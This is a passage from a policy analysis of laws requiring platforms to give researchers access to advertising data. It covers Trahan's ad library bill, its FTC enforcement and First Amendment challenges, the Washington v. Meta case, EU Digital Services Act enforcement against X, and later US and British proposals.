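The bill wouldn't have protected the rest of their work. It has no safe harbor, so Facebook could still have sent the same letter about the extension and closed the same accounts. It also wouldn't have restored the team's access to CrowdTangle, which covers unpaid posts. The team had used Facebook's tools to find that posts from sources of misinformation got six times as much engagement as factual news during the 2020 election. They had also used Ad Observer to discover that ads were missing from Facebook's own library. A library required by law would need that kind of outside check too, since the platform would still be filling it.

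Edelson asked Congress for more than Trahan's bill offered. She wanted the biggest ad platforms to publish all their ads in a machine-readable form that anyone could use, and to make widely seen public posts available to researchers and journalists. She also wanted a safe harbor for researchers who collect data directly, if they handle it responsibly and work under an ethics board. Mozilla and the Knight First Amendment Institute helped develop these policies. The institute had asked Facebook in 2018 to write a safe harbor into its terms, and more than 200 researchers backed the request in 2019.

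Making the ad library fully public would meet Mozilla's objection, because nobody would need a university partner to see the ads. It would also make the privacy problem worse, because the neighbors of the twelve women in the addiction clinic's audience could search the library too. A public library would have to contain less detail than one for academics, and the missing details might be those that reveal discrimination. It would probably be sensible to publish the ads and their buyers and limit the finer audience data to vetted researchers.

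Mislove also suggested helping data donation by giving users a legal right to everything a company holds about them. Facebook let people download their data but left many things out. A volunteer with a full copy could donate it without installing an extension. When Representative Sean Casten of Illinois pointed out that researchers would then need each person's consent, Mislove agreed that this could make the work harder but said researchers were used to it.

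### What happened to voluntary access

In 2021, Facebook had an alternative to scraping, its Facebook Open Research and Transparency program. Clark wrote that the company had invited the NYU team to use it, but that the team declined. Clark also wrote that the program's data on political ad targeting was more comprehensive than what the team had scraped. That may well have been true for the three months the data covered, but it did not include what advertisers did after the 2020 election.

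Facebook also required researchers to sign an agreement before using the Ad Library's programming interface. The agreement limited how they could use and share the data, so other scientists could not check their results against the same records. Researchers also could not rely on the data being accurate. Mislove testified that Facebook had left half of the US population out of one dataset, which cast doubt on numerous studies. Edelson said most misinformation researchers could not get access to CrowdTangle. She rated Twitter as the best platform to study, although many of them could not afford the access it sold.

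Since then the companies have withdrawn much of what they used to provide. Twitter, now X, ended free access for academic researchers in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle in 2024 (Boutopoulou, 2026, *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*). Three years before the closure, Edelson had asked Facebook to open CrowdTangle to more researchers and add figures on how many people saw each post.

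Boutopoulou, the lead author of a report for a British taskforce on researchers' access to platform data, argues that scraping, data donation and access required by law solve different problems, so governments should develop all three. In the European Union, vetted researchers can now request non-public data under the Digital Services Act, while a proposal in the US Senate is still a bill. Meta has agreed, subject to court approval, to default time limits and late-night restrictions for American teenagers. If researchers can't get data from Meta to study whether those limits work, they will have to scrape it or ask teenagers and their parents to donate it.

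## Whether platforms can be compelled, and what later laws have achieved

Meta could close CrowdTangle because no law required it to keep the tool open. Trahan's bill would have required platforms to share ad data with researchers, but someone would have had to enforce it. The requirement would also have had to survive a challenge under the First Amendment, which protects companies' speech as well as people's.

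### How the bill would be enforced

The bill text published by the U.S. House of Representatives gives most of the work to the FTC. The agency would have had 180 days to issue the library rules and could then have revised them every three years. It could have used the ordinary procedure of publishing a draft and taking comments, which is quicker than the one it must follow for most consumer protection rules.

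The bill treats a breach of the library rules as a breach of an FTC rule against unfair or deceptive practices. The FTC generally can't fine a company for a first unfair or deceptive act, but it can seek civil penalties from one that knowingly breaks such a rule. In 2021 the maximum was $43,792 per violation. State attorneys general could also sue for penalties, court orders and compensation for their residents, though not while the FTC was suing the same platform over the same violation.

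The bill doesn't say how to count violations. For a gap like the 100,000 missing ads that Edelson's team found, the maximum penalty would be $43,792 if an incomplete library counts as one violation, or about $4.4 billion if each missing ad counts as one.

Washington State requires platforms to provide their records of political ads to anyone who asks, with a penalty of up to $10,000 per violation. In *State of Washington v. Meta Platforms, Inc* (2026), which reached the Washington Supreme Court, Meta admitted that it had not fully answered requests from three people. The trial judge counted 411 ads twice because they came up in more than one request, then trebled the penalty to $24.7 million because Meta had broken the law intentionally. Three of the nine Supreme Court justices would have counted each ad only once, halving the penalty, but there was no majority for changing it.

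That case also suggests that Trahan's bill authorized little money. It allowed $2 million a year, which Congress would still have had to appropriate. Washington State's legal costs against one company, over a few hundred ads, were about $3.5 million before the judge trebled them too.

### The FTC's own use of the library

The bill would also have the FTC use the library for law enforcement and for studies unrelated to the bill. It lists this use among the things the regulations must require, so on a literal reading it would be mandatory.

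The library would help fraud investigators, who could start from one ad for a fake addiction clinic and look up every other ad the same buyer had run. The FTC can already order companies to hand over such information, but the library would let it search without issuing a formal order that the company could contest.

Political ads are the main reason to worry about this. The library would give the FTC the legal name of every group that spent $500, along with its budgets and the political affiliation of the people it targeted. An administration that disliked an advocacy group could study its campaign without asking a court or telling anyone. The Fourth Circuit objected to a similar power of inspection in *The Washington Post v. David McManus, Jr* (2019), which blocked a Maryland law on political ads. Maryland officials could ask newspapers for six kinds of information about each ad, and the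 judges saw nothing to stop the state from later asking for the names of an ad buyer's donors.

Americans have resisted government data collections before. The Belfer Center's February 2022 article *Congress and Researcher Access to Social Media Data* describes a 1965 proposal for a national data center. Federal agencies then held more than 600 major data sets on about 100 million punch cards and 30,000 computer tapes, and researchers wanted them in one place. Members of Congress feared "dossier banks", and the plan failed. An ad library would be less intrusive, since it would describe groups of viewers and name only advertisers. Still, the bill could have limited the FTC's use of the library to consumer protection cases, or required the agency to record its searches, with almost no effect on research.

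### The First Amendment argument

The constitutional case against a mandatory library is that making a company disclose facts compels it to speak, that the disclosure interferes with its choice of what to publish, and that the government's reasons are not good enough to justify this interference.

Whether platforms can be compelled to disclose data depends largely on how strictly a court examines the law. Under strict scrutiny, which few laws survive, the government must show a compelling interest and use the least restrictive means of serving it. Exacting scrutiny, which courts use for campaign finance disclosure, requires a substantial connection to an important interest and a reasonably close fit. The most lenient test comes from *Zauderer*, a 1985 case about lawyers' advertising. It lets the government require purely factual statements from commercial speakers if the requirement is reasonable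 and not unduly burdensome.

### Is an ad record compelled speech?

Courts have mostly sided with platforms on whether laws can compel them to disclose information. The Fourth Circuit held that the First Amendment protects people from having to state facts as well as opinions. In *X Corp. v. Bonta*, Judge Smith (2024) ruled for the Ninth Circuit that calling a law a transparency measure doesn't exempt it from the First Amendment, because the question is "transparency into what?"

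The California law in that case required social media companies to report twice a year on whether and how they defined hate speech, misinformation and other contentious categories, and on how much content they had flagged in each. Smith applied strict scrutiny because the law made companies give their views on controversial political topics, and he found that it would probably fail that test. But he distinguished it from laws that "merely disclose existing commercial speech".

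An ad library comes much closer to that description. Most of its entries would be copies of ads and facts about their sale. Even the description of the audience is similar to a sales record, since the advertiser paid to reach that audience. The bill also lets each platform use its own ad categories. This is a drawback for research, but it avoids the fault Smith found in California's law, which was that the state chose the controversial topics.

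He did warn that not every fact about a business is commercial speech, giving the example of a law that made a company disclose its managers' political affiliations. A platform could argue that the race or party of an ad's viewers is more like those affiliations than like a price.

Courts also disagree about when the lenient *Zauderer* test applies. In *Moody v. NetChoice, LLC* (2024), the U.S. Supreme Court considered Texas and Florida laws that made platforms explain their decisions to remove posts. It sent both cases back and told the lower courts to ask whether the disclosures "unduly burden expression", citing *Zauderer*. In the Meta case, three Washington justices took this as a sign that the lenient test applies to platforms' factual disclosures. But the Supreme Court did not decide whether either law was constitutional, and two months after *Moody*, Smith refused to apply the test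 to California's reports.

### Does disclosure burden editorial choice?

Maryland's law applied to any site with at least 100,000 monthly visitors that sold political ads. The site had to publish who bought each ad and for how much, and keep further records for the state. The Fourth Circuit reasoned that candidates will accept disclosure to win, but websites sell ads for money and will drop political ads if they cost more to carry than other ads. Google had already stopped taking political ads in Maryland.

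Platforms also stopped taking political ads in Washington. Meta announced a ban there in 2018, and Google and Yahoo stopped taking them too, according to Meta's *Application to the Hon. Elena Kagan for an Extension of Time* (2026). Some political ads still appeared on Meta's platforms. The lead opinion in the Washington Supreme Court, which three justices joined, dismissed the ban as Meta's own business decision. That seems too quick, because if a rule makes one kind of ad unprofitable, fewer of those ads will run, and candidates who can't afford television will suffer most.

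Trahan's bill largely avoids this problem because it covers every kind of ad. A platform would need the same records for a mattress ad as for a campaign ad, so it would gain very little by dropping political ads. Maréchal had defended covering all ads on practical grounds, but it may also be the feature that would most help the bill survive a constitutional challenge.

The bill's threshold of 100 million monthly users would easily exclude small newspapers like Maryland's Cecil Whig, but the largest news sites may reach it. The bill covers any consumer-facing website of that size that sells ads, with no exemption for the press. A news site would have the strongest case against the bill, since the Fourth Circuit limited its ruling to news publishers and treated their choice of ads as part of editing. Exempting news sites would have taken little away from researchers.

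The legal scholar Eric Goldman (2023) argued in a brief in the *Moody* cases that publishers who must disclose their editorial decisions will change them to please regulators. The bill is meant to cause some changes, such as a platform showing housing ads equally to Black and white users because researchers are watching. Goldman's objection is stronger for ads that a platform refuses to run. If the FTC's rules required the library to include those ads, the government could question a platform about every political ad it rejected.

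Some free-speech advocates accept a limited duty to disclose. In the same litigation, the Knight First Amendment Institute (2023) argued that Florida's explanation rule was unconstitutional but that Texas's was not. According to the U.S. Supreme Court, the appeals court in the Texas case had found no undue burden because platforms only needed to "scale up" a complaint process. Trahan's bill can be defended on similar grounds because it would only require platforms to share data they already collect.

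### Is the public interest strong enough?

Maryland lost on this question because its law failed exacting scrutiny, the minimum standard it had to meet. The state wanted to stop foreign interference in elections, but it conceded that Russian operatives had relied mainly on unpaid posts, which the law did not cover. It could not name one foreign political ad that had run on a news site. The Fourth Circuit also thought Maryland could have put the duty on ad buyers instead.

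In Washington, the lead opinion applied the same standard and upheld the law. The law's purpose was to inform voters, and only Meta had all the data on whom the ads targeted and reached. The state's expert estimated that Meta could add a Washington section to its Ad Library for about $200,000. After more than two years of exchanging evidence, Meta had offered no figure, and its lawyer conceded in court that it could comply. Three dissenting justices would have sent the case back for more fact-finding on the burden.

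On this point, Trahan's bill is closer to Washington's law than to Maryland's. Advertisers cannot take over the duty because they don't know the race of the people who saw their ads. Congress would also have had evidence of skewed delivery from experiments, but much less evidence about fraudulent clinics and colleges. Meta already ran an ad library, so it could not plausibly have called the required one unworkable, although covering every advertiser would cost far more than adding one state.

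Giving access only to researchers makes the law narrower, which helps its legal defense, but it weakens the argument that consumers need the information, because they would get it only through published research. Meta made a related point in Washington, where only three people had ever requested records. The Washington Supreme Court answered that journalists and academics can inform many people with a single request. That reasoning would also help Trahan's bill.

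On June 18, 2026, the Washington Supreme Court upheld Meta's liability by six votes to three. Three justices in the majority applied exacting scrutiny and the other three applied *Zauderer*. On November 13, Meta asked the U.S. Supreme Court to take the case, citing the conflict with the Maryland ruling (Clement, Murphy and colleagues, *Petition for Writ of Certiorari*, 2026). In the meantime, a trial judge has paused the order requiring Meta to comply with the law, according to Law360's *Meta Wins Stay Of Wash. Ad Case Amid High Court Cert. Bid*.

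If the Supreme Court takes the case, it could rule only on laws that single out political ads and leave open whether platforms can be required to keep a general ad library. But Meta also argues that the only public interest strong enough to justify burdening political speech is preventing the exchange of money for official favors. If the court agreed, the political part of Trahan's library would be at serious risk of being struck down.

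The bill would probably have survived a legal challenge over commercial ads, but there was a real risk that courts would strike it down for political ones. A court could have tried to uphold it for commercial ads only. Platforms would then have had to decide which ads were political, and any ad they labeled political would have disappeared from the library.

### What Europe's law has achieved

The European Union's Digital Services Act shows what happens when a law requires ad libraries, though it can't settle the American constitutional question. Article 39 requires platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to keep a repository that anyone can search, showing each ad, who paid for it, when it ran, the main targeting criteria and how many people it reached. The repository must also include posts that users have declared to be commercial, which would cover some of the paid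 influencers that Trahan's bill misses.

Article 39 requires less in other ways, since it doesn't make platforms disclose what an ad cost, what objective the advertiser chose or the race of the people who saw it. Researchers can use such a repository to find scams, but often can't use it to explain why a job ad went mostly to men.

Article 40 covers other data. It lets researchers apply to a national regulator for non-public data if they belong to a research organization and are studying risks to the EU, such as threats to elections or children. It also requires platforms to give qualified researchers, including some at nonprofits, access to data that is already public. Trahan's bill had no equivalent of either provision.

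The European Commission's *Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act* (2025) announced the first penalty under the act on December 5, 2025. The Commission found X's paid blue checkmark deceptive because anyone could buy "verified" status. It also fined X over its ad repository and its failure to give researchers public data. Pingen (2026), in *EU Fines X €120 Million in First DSA Non-Compliance Decision*, reports that the repository was unreliable and not transparent enough for researchers to examine potential threats. According to the European Audiovisual Observatory's *European Commission fines X €120 million under the Digital Services Act*, X had stopped researchers from collecting public data independently, and its own application process was full of obstacles.

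The Commission had opened the case in December 2023, so researchers spent two years with a legal right to a repository that did not work properly. X then had another 90 working days, until about April 2026, to fix the repository and researchers' access. The fine was lower than expected and did not take into account the revenue of Elon Musk's other companies, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk’s X Fined as EU Escalates Free-Speech Clash With US* (2025). A company of X's size could easily pay that much and carry on as before.

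In October 2025 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta and TikTok had made it too hard for researchers to get public data. On the day it fined X, it closed a separate case about TikTok's ad repository after TikTok promised to show ads in full and update the repository within 24 hours. That may be the more useful result for researchers, since it dealt with specific defects. Trahan's bill would have let the FTC write such details into its rules from the start, although 180 days is not long to do it.

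### Later bills and the British proposal

In 2022 Trahan introduced a much broader bill, the Digital Services Oversight and Safety Act, which also died without a vote. It would have created a bureau within the FTC to oversee large platforms, including an office to certify researchers for access to the platforms' data. Her 2021 bill did not assign anyone to certify researchers.

The Platform Accountability and Transparency Act takes a different approach from Trahan's 2021 bill and goes further. Researchers would send proposals to the National Science Foundation, a federal agency that funds scientific research, and platforms would have to make approved projects possible under strict privacy protections, according to Senator Chris Coons's office. Coons and Senators Rob Portman and Amy Klobuchar released a draft in December 2021, based on a proposal by Nate Persily of Stanford University. Coons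 and Bill Cassidy, a Louisiana Republican, reintroduced the bill on January 7, 2026.

Platforms would also have to publish an ad library, statistics on content moderation, real-time data on viral posts and descriptions of their ranking algorithms. Researchers who automatically collect public-facing data would get legal protection if they followed privacy safeguards. Trahan's 2021 bill did not include this protection.

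The wider scope brings more legal risk. Statistics on content moderation resemble the reports that Smith ruled against much more than ad records do, especially if the government chooses the categories. The Belfer Center article also argued that Congress should pass a privacy law before giving researchers user data, and expressed doubt that university ethics boards would be a reliable safeguard. Two researchers gave its author opposite answers on whether their boards would treat a study using people's images for deepfakes as human-subjects research. A national body that reviews proposals could apply one standard, though the National Science Foundation would need staff who understand platform data.

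Britain is considering an institution to give researchers access to social media data. *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data* (Gardener, 2026) summarizes an independent taskforce's September recommendations. The taskforce proposed a body, established by law, that would accredit researchers, manage the data and provide secure access, so that each university would not have to negotiate with each platform. It also wanted clearer legal guidance on scraping and common standards for data donation.

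These are still only recommendations. The bill from Coons and Cassidy has a sponsor from each party, which Trahan's never had, but it will lapse if Congress does not pass it before the current session ends on January 3, 2027.
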